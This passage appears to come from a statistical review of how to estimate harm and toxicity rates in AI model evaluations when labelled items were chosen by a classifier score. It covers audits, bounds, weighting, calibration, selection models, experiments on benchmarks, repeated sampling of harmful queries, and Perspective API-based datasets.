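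The raters also checked 600 flagged posts, so the published figures are enough to work recall out:

| Judge's verdict | Posts | Share the raters confirmed as disclosures | Implied disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high confidence | 6,220 | 88.0% | 5,480 |
| Flagged, medium confidence | 3,381 | 58.9% | 1,990 |
| Unflagged | 34,987 | 1.7% | 580 |

The judge therefore missed about 580 of 8,050 disclosures, or 7%, with an interval of about 3% to 14% from noise in the audit alone. (The table uses the appendix's count of unflagged posts, which agrees with the total. Using the main text's count of 33,480 barely changes the result.) The main analysis counts only the high-confidence flags, so it also leaves out the 1,990 medium-confidence disclosures and misses 32% in all. Luo and colleagues chose that rule to be conservative, and the disclosure rate they report, 14.0% of posts, is below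 the 18% that the table implies.

An audit result of 1.7% thus goes with a judge that missed 7% of disclosures, while the running example's 1.84% goes with a classifier that missed 87.5% of harm. The miss rates differ because the Moltbook judge flagged 22% of posts and was mostly right, whereas the weak classifier selected 5% of responses and was mostly wrong. Without an audit, the evaluator can't compute recall, because recall on the selected set alone is 100% by construction. This is an extreme case of what medical researchers call verification bias.

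Luo and colleagues do apply the 1.7% correctly in a later test. They find that agents tend to resemble their owners, and that the agents with the closest resemblance are more likely to disclose. To see whether the judge's errors could explain that link, they relabelled posts at random 1,000 times, turning each unflagged post into a disclosure with probability 1.7%. The association stayed positive every time. But they used the same probability for every agent, so the test can't show what would happen if the judge missed more disclosures for some kinds of agent than for others.

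*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) uses the same name for an audit of Reddit comments. The researchers had audited comments from 2016 and 2017, then labelled another 400 unflagged ones from 2020 to check that the classifier still worked. They found violations in 1.25% of the 400 and accounted for the missed share in their confidence intervals, which is good practice. Whether 1.25% is near zero, as the study describes it, depends on what share of comments the classifier flags. About one in five flagged comments was a violation. If the classifier flagged 5% of comments, the violations it caught would make up 1% of all comments and the ones it missed 1.2%, so it would miss more than half of all violations.

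### What follows without an audit

Sometimes nobody can run an audit, for instance because the company has deleted the unselected conversations, but the existing labels still limit what the population rate can be. The rate is 0.25% (250/100,000) if none of the 95,000 unread responses is harmful, and 95.25% if all of them are. These worst-case bounds assume nothing about the selection, and the gap between them equals the share of the population that nobody labelled.

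The lower bound can refute a claim that harmful responses are rare. If a developer claims that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, finding 250 harmful responses in a set of 100,000 refutes the claim, whatever the unlabelled responses contain. Labelling the same responses could not have confirmed the claim, whatever the results, because the upper bound can't fall below the unlabelled share.

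The upper bound falls a great deal if we assume that the unread responses are on average no more harmful than the labelled ones. At most 5% of the population is then harmful. If the unread responses are no more harmful than the lower-scoring half of the labelled set, where the rate was 4.4%, the limit falls to 4.4%. Both assumptions hold for any classifier whose harmful share rises steadily with the score. Torabi and colleagues decided against relying on a steady rise because Facebook had hundreds of classifiers and many didn't show one. The bound requires only a comparison of averages, so it can still hold if the harmful share dips slightly at some scores. But if someone has already removed most of the high-scoring harmful content, the unread responses could be more harmful than the labelled ones. Even when the assumption holds, a limit of 5% is too high to show that harm is rarer than one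 in 1,000.

### Estimating the selection probabilities

To estimate a single number from the selected labels, the evaluator needs a model of either the selection or the target quantity. Evaluators usually model selection by recording features of every response, such as its score, topic, language and length, and fitting a model that predicts which responses entered the set. They then weight each label by the inverse of the response's predicted probability of selection, treating that probability as known. Survey researchers seldom have such features for a whole population, so Kim and Wang fit their model on a separate random sample that records the features and whether each member also belongs to the large dataset whose selection they are modeling. Someone evaluating an AI system can often do without the separate sample, because a computer can extract features from every stored response.

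Kim and Wang's method makes two assumptions. *Ignorability* means that, among items with the same features, selection is independent of the target quantity. *Positivity* means that every item had some chance of selection. The complaints example violates ignorability. The selected items' scores already have the same distribution as the population's, so a model based on the score gives every label the same weight and the estimate stays at 5%.

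A hard cut-off satisfies ignorability, because the score alone decides which responses enter the set, but every response below the cut-off has a selection probability of zero. A model that includes the score will correctly estimate a probability of 1 for each of the top 5,000, so all the weights are equal and the estimate is again 5%. A smooth model, such as a logistic regression, may predict small positive probabilities for low-scoring responses, which would give them large weights, but those responses have no labels to weight.

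If the model leaves out the score, ignorability fails unless the score is unrelated to harm once the topic and length are known, because the selected responses within each topic are the high-scoring ones. The predicted selection probabilities will still look acceptable, since some responses on every topic and of every length were selected.

### Extending a calibration curve

The alternative is to model the target with a *calibration curve*, which gives the harmful share of items at each score. The evaluator fits the curve to the labels, uses it to estimate a value for every response in the population, and averages those values. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that sampling high scores heavily doesn't distort the curve, because the draw at any given score is still random. In their simulations, they labelled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands, and the estimates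 were close to the truth even for a weak classifier.

Facebook was running a system of this kind by 2020. It divides the score range into five to ten equal buckets and estimates the violating share in each from the labels plus a weak prior (a starting assumption that counts like a fraction of an extra label). It weights the buckets by how much content they hold. For rare violations, the company reports the upper end of the 95% interval, since a day's labels may include no violations. Torabi and colleagues tested this method on a policy that 3 items in 10,000 violated, using real scores and simulated labels. With more than 20,000 labels, the true rate exceeded the reported limit about as often as it should. The older method, resampling the labels, more often set the limit below the true rate.

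Facebook's sampling puts at least one label in every bucket, so the model only has to smooth the estimates for buckets with few labels. For a bucket with no labels, it uses the prior, which is centred on 50%. If the top 5,000 responses filled one bucket with an estimated rate of 5%, and the other 95,000 fell in buckets without labels, the overall estimate would be 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 48%, nearly all of it from the prior.

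An evaluator could instead fit a curve to the harmful share above the cut-off and extend it below. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and the harmful share is 5.6% in the upper half of the selected set and 4.4% in the lower half, as before. A logistic curve through those two points implies a population rate of 2.2%. A straight line through them, held at zero where it would go negative, implies 1.1%. Both fit the labels equally well. Sampling noise in the two shares also means that the logistic estimate could range from about 1.1% to 5%. That interval, from 5,000 labels and an assumed curve, is wider than the one the audit gave with 300 extra labels and no curve.

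Evaluators may also want to apply a calibration curve from one dataset to another, for example from an old model's responses to a new model's. Wu and Resnick simulated this with a first dataset in which 20% of items were positive and a second in which 60% were. Within each class, the classifier's scores followed the same distribution in both datasets, so the calibration curve had to change. Applying the first dataset's curve to the second gave an estimate of 52.6% positive with a strong classifier and 23.9% with a weak one.

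The estimate is even worse in the running example. Suppose a new model is harmful 10% of the time, and the classifier still scores 12.5% of harmful responses and 4.8% of harmless ones above the cut-off. Then 5.6% of the new responses are above it, compared with 5% before. Using the old harmful shares, 5% above the cut-off and 1.84% below, the estimate is still 2.0%, even though the true rate has risen from 2% to 10%. The estimate can never exceed 5% because it is a weighted average of those two shares.

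Assuming that the two score distributions are stable, as the Rogan–Gladen correction in effect does, would recover the 10%. But that assumption can also fail. When Wu and Resnick kept the curve stable instead, a method that assumed stable score distributions gave an estimate of 98% with the weak classifier, when the true value was 33%. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues avoid having to choose between these assumptions by drawing and labelling a new probability sample every day.

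### Heckman's selection model

Weighting and calibration curves both assume that selection is unrelated to harm once the recorded features are known. The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s that drops this assumption. For a yes-or-no target it has two parts:

an item enters the set if a·x + b·z + u > 0,

an item is harmful if c·x + e > 0.

Here x stands for the recorded features, and u and e are unrecorded influences assumed to be jointly normal. If u and e are correlated, items selected for unrecorded reasons are unusually likely, or unlikely, to be harmful. The model estimates that correlation and corrects for it. Doing this credibly requires z, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome.

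Much of the practical experience comes from HIV surveys, in which some people refuse a test. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as z. Interviewers differ in how many people they persuade to take the test, and the survey's design, not HIV status, determines who visits whom. In AI evaluation, z could be the reviewer on duty, if conversations reach reviewers by chance and some reviewers select far more of them than others.

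The corrections can be large and sensitive to details. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who took the test had HIV. Selection models gave estimates of 33% to 39% for all the women, depending on the choice of z and the assumed joint distribution of u and e. One model that used a gift voucher as z had an interval from 23% to 42%, which includes the uncorrected 27%. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* compared methods across seven African countries. Weighting and imputation changed most estimates only slightly, while selection models raised several. When the researchers looked only at people who had completed an interview, the estimated bias did not match the main analysis in size or direction.

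This model also fails when the cut-off is hard. Responses with the same score are then either all selected or all excluded, so no variable z can affect selection among them, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumed normal distributions. A cut-off that had moved for some unrelated reason, such as a staff shortage, would help, but only over the range of scores it moved through.

### When to rely on a model

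Models are most defensible when selection was loose and the evaluator recorded the factors that influenced it. If complaints depend mainly on topic and length, weighting by those features will probably remove much of the bias. Evaluators can also combine weights with a model of the target. Kim and Wang give an estimator that is approximately unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct, although the weights are certain to be wrong after a hard cut-off. When the passed-over items no longer exist, a model may be the only option, and fitting several models with different assumptions at least shows how much the estimate depends on those assumptions.

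The main argument against models is that their assumptions concern the responses nobody has read. A model's confidence interval is calculated as if those assumptions were true, so it can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

There's little reason to accept that risk while the unselected responses are still in storage. In the running example, the audit adds 6% to the labelling cost. A model can still make the audit more precise if its predictions replace the judge's in the difference estimator from the previous section, and even a bad model won't bias that estimator.

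## Experiments on data with every outcome known

An experimenter can test these methods on a dataset that already records every outcome. The experimenter hides all the outcomes except those selected by the rule under test, estimates the population figure from the selected outcomes, and compares the estimate with the true figure. Repeating the draw many times separates bias from noise. It also gives the *coverage* of the confidence intervals, which is the share that contain the true value. If 95% intervals have 70% coverage, they miss the true value six times as often as they should.

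Many of the examples so far used invented outcomes. With real outcomes, the data determine the relation between the proxy and the target, so there is no need to assume a bell curve or a straight line.

### Satisfaction ratings with a mild selection bias

Kawano and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated all 68,371 responses for satisfaction from 1 to 100. (It is unrelated to the judge-correction method of the same name.) A participant's opening message went to up to four models, and the participant picked one response to continue from. In each later turn, the participant picked between two responses from the same model. The average rating was 81.7 for picked responses and 54.1 for rejected ones.

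The experimenters imitated a sample that nobody had designed by drawing picked responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones. They then estimated average satisfaction as if the draw had been random. They did this 100 times for each of the 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The data defect correlation was 0.029 in magnitude when they sampled 5% of the population. The bias persisted as they collected more labels, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

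Other figures in the paper show roughly how large these effects should be. The errors reported for random samples imply that the ratings have a standard deviation of about 28 points. Meng's identity then gives a bias of 0.029 × 4.36 × 28, or about 3.5 points on the 100-point scale. Counting bias as well as noise, the 3,419 labels estimate the average over all groups about as accurately as 63 random labels would. Coverage would also fall as more responses are labelled, as in Meng's big data paradox. In a group of average size, a bias of 3.5 points would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to roughly 84% with 5% of the responses labelled, 72% with 10% and 46% with 20%.

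As a control, Kawano and colleagues sampled at random within each group of the same dataset. Coverage stayed between 94% and 96% for every estimator they tried.

Prediction-powered inference without weights can't remove this bias, because it corrects only the part that the judge's scores capture. Their judge was a small language model that predicted each rating from the conversation. Its predictions were fairly good, and their correlation with the real ratings was 0.40. But its scores for picked and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while people's ratings differed by about 28. The correction therefore removes less than a fifth of the bias and leaves almost 3 points.

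The selection in this experiment was mild. The sampling rates imply that participants picked about two in five responses and that the true average was near 65. An evaluator who labelled only rejected responses would have estimated 54. The experiment also differs from a safety evaluation, because satisfaction isn't rare and the selection depended on a user's choice instead of a classifier's score.

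### Benchmark questions chosen by how earlier models did

To save money, some evaluators run a model on a small set of benchmark questions and predict its score on the full benchmark. They choose the questions with a statistical model fitted to other language models' results, so the proxy used for selection is how earlier models did on each question.

Kawano and colleagues summarise two tests of this practice. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that no method consistently beat the average of a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to fit the predictor. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) looked at ranking models instead of scoring them. It found that ranking two models of similar accuracy consistently requires a subset so large that random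 sampling is competitive with the selection methods.

A made-up benchmark shows how the first failure can happen. Suppose some earlier models could solve 60% of the questions and none could solve the other 40%. The unsolved questions don't distinguish between the earlier models, so a selection method may leave them out and predict a score of zero on them. If a new model solves 90% of the first group and half of the second, its true score is 74%, but the method predicts 54%. A random subset would include the unsolved questions in proportion to their share of the benchmark.

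Noise partly explains the ranking result. Suppose two models disagree on a fifth of the questions. If their accuracy differs by two percentage points, a random subset needs about 1,350 questions to rank them correctly 95% of the time. If it differs by ten points, about 50 questions are enough. Choosing questions cleverly can help most when the subset is small, but small subsets can't reliably separate close models anyway.

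Earlier models' results are safer to use for adjusting an estimate than for choosing the questions. Kawano and colleagues tested this on 9,324 questions from a public leaderboard, evaluating Microsoft's model phi-4. They drew 10% of the questions at random within each of 34 task types and used three kinds of historical record to predict phi-4's answers. The table gives the typical error for a task type, in percentage points of accuracy.

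| Historical record | Correlation with phi-4's results | Random sample alone | PPI | PPI with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier maths model | 0.31 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| One earlier general model | 0.33 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of earlier models that were right | 0.61 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Plain PPI made the estimates worse with either single model. Subtracting a prediction reduces the variance only if its correlation with the outcome is more than half the ratio of the prediction's standard deviation to the outcome's. When the two have similar spreads, the correlation has to exceed about 0.5. Tuning the weight on the prediction avoided most of the harm, and also pooling information across related task types reduced the error to 5.9 points with the strongest record. Coverage was between 93% and 95% throughout. A poor record therefore made the estimates somewhat less precise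 here but didn't bias them.

### When a chosen subset beats a random one

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for choosing items. It aims to estimate how well a judge's scores agree with human scores, as measured by four agreement statistics. The evaluator can afford human scores for only a few texts, but can get scores for all of them from the judge and several other language models.

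The method draws 20 random subsets of the required size. For each one, it computes how well the judge agrees with the other models, then keeps the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the texts. People then score only that subset. The assumption is that a subset typical for agreement between models is also typical for agreement between the judge and people.

Unell and colleagues tested this in 75 settings, combining five judges with 15 sets of human scores for stories, news summaries and medical texts. Each setting had 300 texts with human scores, so the true agreement was known, and they ran 40 trials with between 5 and 50 texts in the subset. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human scores to reach the same error. For one set of medical texts, they estimate the method would save 25 expert annotations,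 worth about $1,040 at $500 an hour.

The method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, the headline figure, but each comparison used the error averaged over 40 trials, which lets a small advantage show up reliably. In single trials, the method won 53.8% of the time. An evaluator runs the study once, so the lower figure describes their chance of doing better than a random draw.

The advantage also shrinks as the subset grows. For one of the four statistics, the intraclass correlation, the method beat random selection in 64% of single trials with 5 texts and 48% with 50. In some settings it did worse than random selection on average. The paper attributes these losses to subsets that were typical for the models but not for people, and it doesn't resolve how an evaluator could predict the gain.

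One reason for such a pattern is that an estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose a selection method halves the variance but adds a bias of 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. With n labels, the average squared error is (0.5/n + 0.01)σ², compared with σ²/n for a random sample. The selected set gives a smaller error with fewer than 50 labels and a larger error with more. Unell and colleagues make a similar case for accepting some bias when labels are scarce, since an unbiased estimate from five texts may be too noisy to use.

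Much of the difference between *Metric Match* and the benchmark subsets comes from how they select items. *Metric Match* only picks among random subsets, so it rules out no type of text in advance. Its proxy also comes from the tested judge's own scores on the texts under study. The benchmark methods assume that earlier models' results still apply to a new one, and that assumption is weakest for the most capable models, which evaluators most want to test. Taking the top of a classifier's ranking is much more extreme than either method, because it excludes most of the population and selects only high-scoring items.

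### Random draws guided by uncertainty

Evaluators can also favour the most informative items and then correct for the bias this introduces. In machine learning, this approach goes back to *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021). Researchers had long used *active learning*, in which a model's uncertainty determines which training examples to label. Kossen and colleagues applied the idea to test data, pointing out that test labels cost just as much. They showed that choosing which test items to label in this way introduces a bias, and that an evaluator can remove it while also reducing variance. They demonstrated this on image datasets with several types of model.

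The best items for testing differ from the best ones for training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 90% of the items and a 40% chance on the other 10%, for an overall error rate of 4.9%. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the ideal selection probability is proportional to the square root of the chance of an error, so each uncertain item should be about six times as likely to be sampled as each confident one. This rule requires fewer than half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. An evaluator who omits the estimator's weights will report an error rate of 17%, or 40% if they label only the uncertain items.

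*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a follow-up, explains that evaluators usually choose the items in steps so that each label can inform the next choice. The selection probabilities therefore change along the way, and the correction has to account for this. Later methods combine active selection with predictions. Kawano and colleagues describe one by Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), which chooses questions adaptively under a fixed budget and predicts the remaining answers from other language models' past results.

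A simpler design groups the items by the model's confidence and samples at random within each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and MMMU-Pro, a similar set that includes images. Both sets have answer keys, so the experimenters could hide the answers and simulate 5,000 audits at each of five budgets.

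The models' stated confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points. The audits still worked because they used the confidence only to sort the answers into groups. For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, the estimates had almost no bias at any budget.

Precision depended heavily on how the labels were divided between groups. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when sampling in proportion to group size, 2.41 with the best possible division, and 4.56 when sampling equally from every group. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal division was only as precise as a random sample of about 75. Most answers were in a few large groups, so these results support Liu and colleagues' advice to start with proportional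 allocation.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether using a language model as a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. They had each of eight models judge the other seven (56 pairs) and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge reduced the labels needed in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Judges' overall accuracy poorly predicted which pairs these would be. One judge was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human labels as a direct random audit. Another was right about a much weaker model's answers 89% of the time and would have reduced the labels by about 31%. When most answers are correct, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly all of them, even if it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

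Even these savings are optimistic, because the calculation assumes unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible mix of right and wrong answers for calibration, and it leaves out the work of finding that mix. It also compares the judge with a simple random audit rather than a stratified audit, which would have been a stronger baseline.

### Ten thousand responses to the same query

The experiments above treat each outcome as fixed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead measured how a model's responses to the same prompt vary. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with nothing added to get around a model's safeguards, and drew 10,000 responses to each from five fairly small open models. An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful. For comparison, they also took one *greedy* response per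 request, for which the model always chooses its most likely next word.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One column gives the share of queries whose single greedy response was harmful, and the other gives the share that produced at least one harmful response over repeated attempts. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B is harmful 74% of the time. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. The columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of responses, since the repeated responses used a temperature of 1 and the greedy ones had no randomness. But the comparison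 shows that one response per query can make a small probability look like zero. The order of the models can also change, as Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B with one response per query, but to more of them with 1,000.

The share of queries with at least one flagged response is very sensitive to label error. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of queries would have a flagged response even for a perfectly safe model. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge's false-alarm rate can't have been much above 1 in 50,000 on average, or more queries would have had a flagged response. To produce the whole 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate would have to be about seven times as high on its responses. That isn't impossible, because different models write different kinds of harmless response, but label error seems unlikely to account for most of the gap between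 the two models.

Experiments that draw only a few responses per prompt can miss queries that rarely produce a harmful response. If the chance of a harmful response is 1 in 1,000, five responses will include one only 0.5% of the time. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew up to five responses per prompt from small models and judged them by simple rules. They concluded that about three responses reveal most of the vulnerability that can be observed in practice. However, the measured vulnerability can level off within five responses even if many queries with rare harmful responses remain undetected.

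The number of responses to draw per query depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Queries with a tiny probability of harm contribute little to the average rate of harm, and Miller's advice to spend the budget on more prompts still applies when estimating that average. An evaluator interested in the risk on a particular query, or the worst case across a large deployment, needs to estimate those tiny probabilities. If a million queries a day each had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the model would produce about one harmful response a day.

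Drawing 10,000 responses per query is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a less safe variant of the model and reweight the results. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the probability that the variant gives it, then

estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the variant's responses,

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 if not. This is the same idea as dividing by a selection probability. A harmful response that is 100 times as likely from the variant as from the original counts as a hundredth of a response. As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the average is unbiased only if the variant has some chance of giving every harmful response that the original could give. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could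 estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500.

They also found that ordinary rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to the risk when users word the same request differently.

### Differences between runs and between trained models

The overall score on a safety benchmark also changes between repeated runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a benchmark's 440 unsafe instructions that a model fulfilled. They ran the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores differed enough that a researcher's conclusion might depend on a lucky or unlucky run, and they generally varied more for models with extra training (*fine-tuning*) than for the original ones.

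They also repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, five versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model had scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. All the versions answered the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the range. Randomness in the responses would typically produce a range of less than 0.05 across five identical models, even if all the variance were between responses to the same prompt. The rest probably reflects real differences between the trained models, though the most extreme of many comparisons will look large partly by chance. The scores also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, where each model always gives the same response to a prompt.

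An evaluator can't reduce this kind of variation by drawing more responses from one trained model. If the claim is about a training method, the population includes the other models that the same method could have produced, so the evaluator needs to test several of them.

None of these experiments selected prompts by a safety classifier's score and compared their within-prompt variance with that of the full population. That would need a random sample of ordinary prompts, a score for every prompt and at least two labelled responses to each. The experimenter could then apply different selection rules, such as a cut-off or a borderline rule, and see how the variances changed. The 313 queries that Angell and colleagues used have unusually precise failure rates, but they are all harmful requests. A classifier would presumably give most of them high scores, leaving few low-scoring prompts for comparison.

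## Toxicity and safety datasets chosen by a classifier score

Published safety datasets can't be used for that experiment, because their builders labelled few or none of the texts that the classifier scored low. They do show how selection by score has affected real measurements. The early datasets relied on the Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but newer datasets have the same problems.

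### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues made RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 by splitting each web sentence from their four equal-sized score bands into a prompt and a continuation. They then had language models write 25 new continuations of each prompt. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5.

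An average over all these prompts reflects a mixture that the sampling created. Half of the sentences scored 0.5 or more. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites the original paper's figure that only 4.3% of documents scored that high in GPT-2's training text, which resembles the dataset's source. Toxic text is therefore overrepresented by a factor of roughly twelve, although sentences and documents aren't quite comparable.

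Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, which removes only some of the distortion. Gehman and colleagues applied the bands to whole sentences. About 50,000 sentences scored at least 0.5, but only 21,744 prompts did so on their own. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are therefore openings of sentences that scored as toxic overall, and these may lead a model towards toxic text more often than ordinary openings do. The model that Welbl and colleagues tested had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and 0.16 with no prompt. Prompted and unprompted text also differ in other ways, which may explain some of that gap.

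The averages can be used to compare models on the same prompts, as long as the same version of Perspective scores all the continuations. Someone who knew how many source sentences fell into each band could also weight the prompts to estimate toxicity on ordinary web text. That estimate still wouldn't measure how often a chatbot's users see toxic replies, because people don't send chatbots half-sentences from web pages.

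Taking the highest of 25 scores also selects by score. If Perspective scored 1% of harmless continuations above 0.5, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

### Changes to Perspective

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the whole dataset with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The number of sentences in the top band fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

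Some of that drop would have happened even if the new version had been no more lenient. High-scoring sentences are rare on the web, so many of those in the top band were probably there because the old version had overrated them. A new version with different errors would give them lower scores. But Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored five models' continuations, which nobody had selected by score, and measured toxicity fell there too. So the new version seems to have been more lenient, though the dataset's sampling probably exaggerated the change.

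The changes affected comparisons between models. The HELM benchmark suite had toxicity results for 37 models, some scored earlier than others. Rescoring changed the measured share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Rescoring the same text from a recent detoxification method lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236. A researcher who scores a new method with the current version of the classifier, but copies the older methods' published results, will mistake the effect of the classifier's change for an improvement from the new method.

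*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Users couldn't choose a fixed version, and updates often came without notice. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 and won't help users migrate. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old results. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers study the tool but can't be used to score a new model's output.

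Researchers have not built a shared replacement, and Hartmann and colleagues discuss why. Newer studies often use a language model as the judge, or a publicly downloadable safety classifier such as Llama Guard. Keeping a downloaded copy prevents unannounced changes to the scores, but it doesn't affect the bias from selecting examples by score.

### False positives after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues examined whether people also judged a model to be less toxic when its Perspective scores were lower. To reduce their model's toxicity, they removed high-scoring documents from its training data, rejected outputs that a separate classifier scored highly, and steered the model away from toxic text during generation. Together, these methods reduced the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

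They then took 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three people rated each one. Few continuations from the detoxified versions had high Perspective scores, so they over-sampled those that did and weighted the ratings to compensate. On the weighted averages, the raters agreed that the methods had reduced toxicity, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally got lower toxicity ratings.

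The continuations that scored above 0.75 gave a different result. After strong detoxification, human raters found that most of them weren't toxic. This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose it flags 60% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts from 4% to 0.2%:

| Per 100,000 texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 4,000 | 200 |
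| Toxic texts flagged | 2,400 | 120 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 480 | 499 |
| Share of all texts flagged | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 83% | 19% |

As toxic texts become rarer, the number of false alarms stays about the same, so they make up most of the highest-scoring texts. A developer can push the flagged share below about 0.5% only by making the model avoid harmless text that the classifier flags. Welbl and colleagues found signs of this. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering also worsened the model's predictions of text about marginalised groups more than its predictions of other text.

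Filtering outputs with a separate classifier probably strengthens the effect. If a continuation passes a strict filter and still gets a high Perspective score, the two classifiers usually disagree about it, and Perspective is more likely to have scored it wrongly than most other continuations.

Perspective's scores also need adjusting for how rare toxicity is. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them on a set of texts that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a set, the odds are 9 to 1. In a population where 2% of texts are toxic, the same score gives odds of 9 × 2/98, or a chance of about 16%. If only 0.2% are toxic, the chance is about 2%. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts each have the same distribution of scores in every population, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

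A set taken from the top of such a ranking will also over-represent whatever the classifier overrates. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts for the strictly filtered model, the toxicity probability based on Perspective scores was 0.22 for tweets in African-American English and 0.14 for tweets in white-aligned English. People rated 100 continuations from each group and judged 2% of the first group and 4% of the second toxic, with standard errors of 3 and 4 percentage points. Those samples are too small to rule out a modest difference, but they don't support the difference in the Perspective results.

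### Assumed labels in ToxicChat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, collected opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled them as toxic or non-toxic. To save work, they counted every message with a Perspective score below about 0.037 as non-toxic without human labelling. This covered 4,668 of the 7,599 messages in the first stage. They labelled the other 2,931 by hand, and later another 2,756 to enlarge the test set.

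They then tested existing classifiers on the data. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages. This recall is slightly too high, because toxic messages that scored below the first-stage cut-off were not counted as toxic, and so were not counted as missed.

The 2.7% recall is probably only slightly overstated. In a pilot, only 1 of 48 toxic messages fell below the cut-off, and correcting for that share would lower the recall to about 2.6%. With so few examples, the share could be as high as 11%, but even then the recall would be 2.4%. If Lin and colleagues also used the pilot to choose the cut-off, as the cut-off's odd value suggests, they probably missed a larger share than the pilot implies. The extra messages labelled in the second stage could serve as an audit sample if nobody filtered them by score.

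The same classifier score can be good at ruling out harmless text at a low threshold even if it misses most toxic text at a high one. A cut-off of 0.037 kept 47 of the pilot's 48 toxic messages and reduced the labelling work by about 60%. A cut-off of 0.7 would have left almost nothing to study, since the published rates are consistent with a test set in which Perspective flagged 11 messages, 10 of them toxic.

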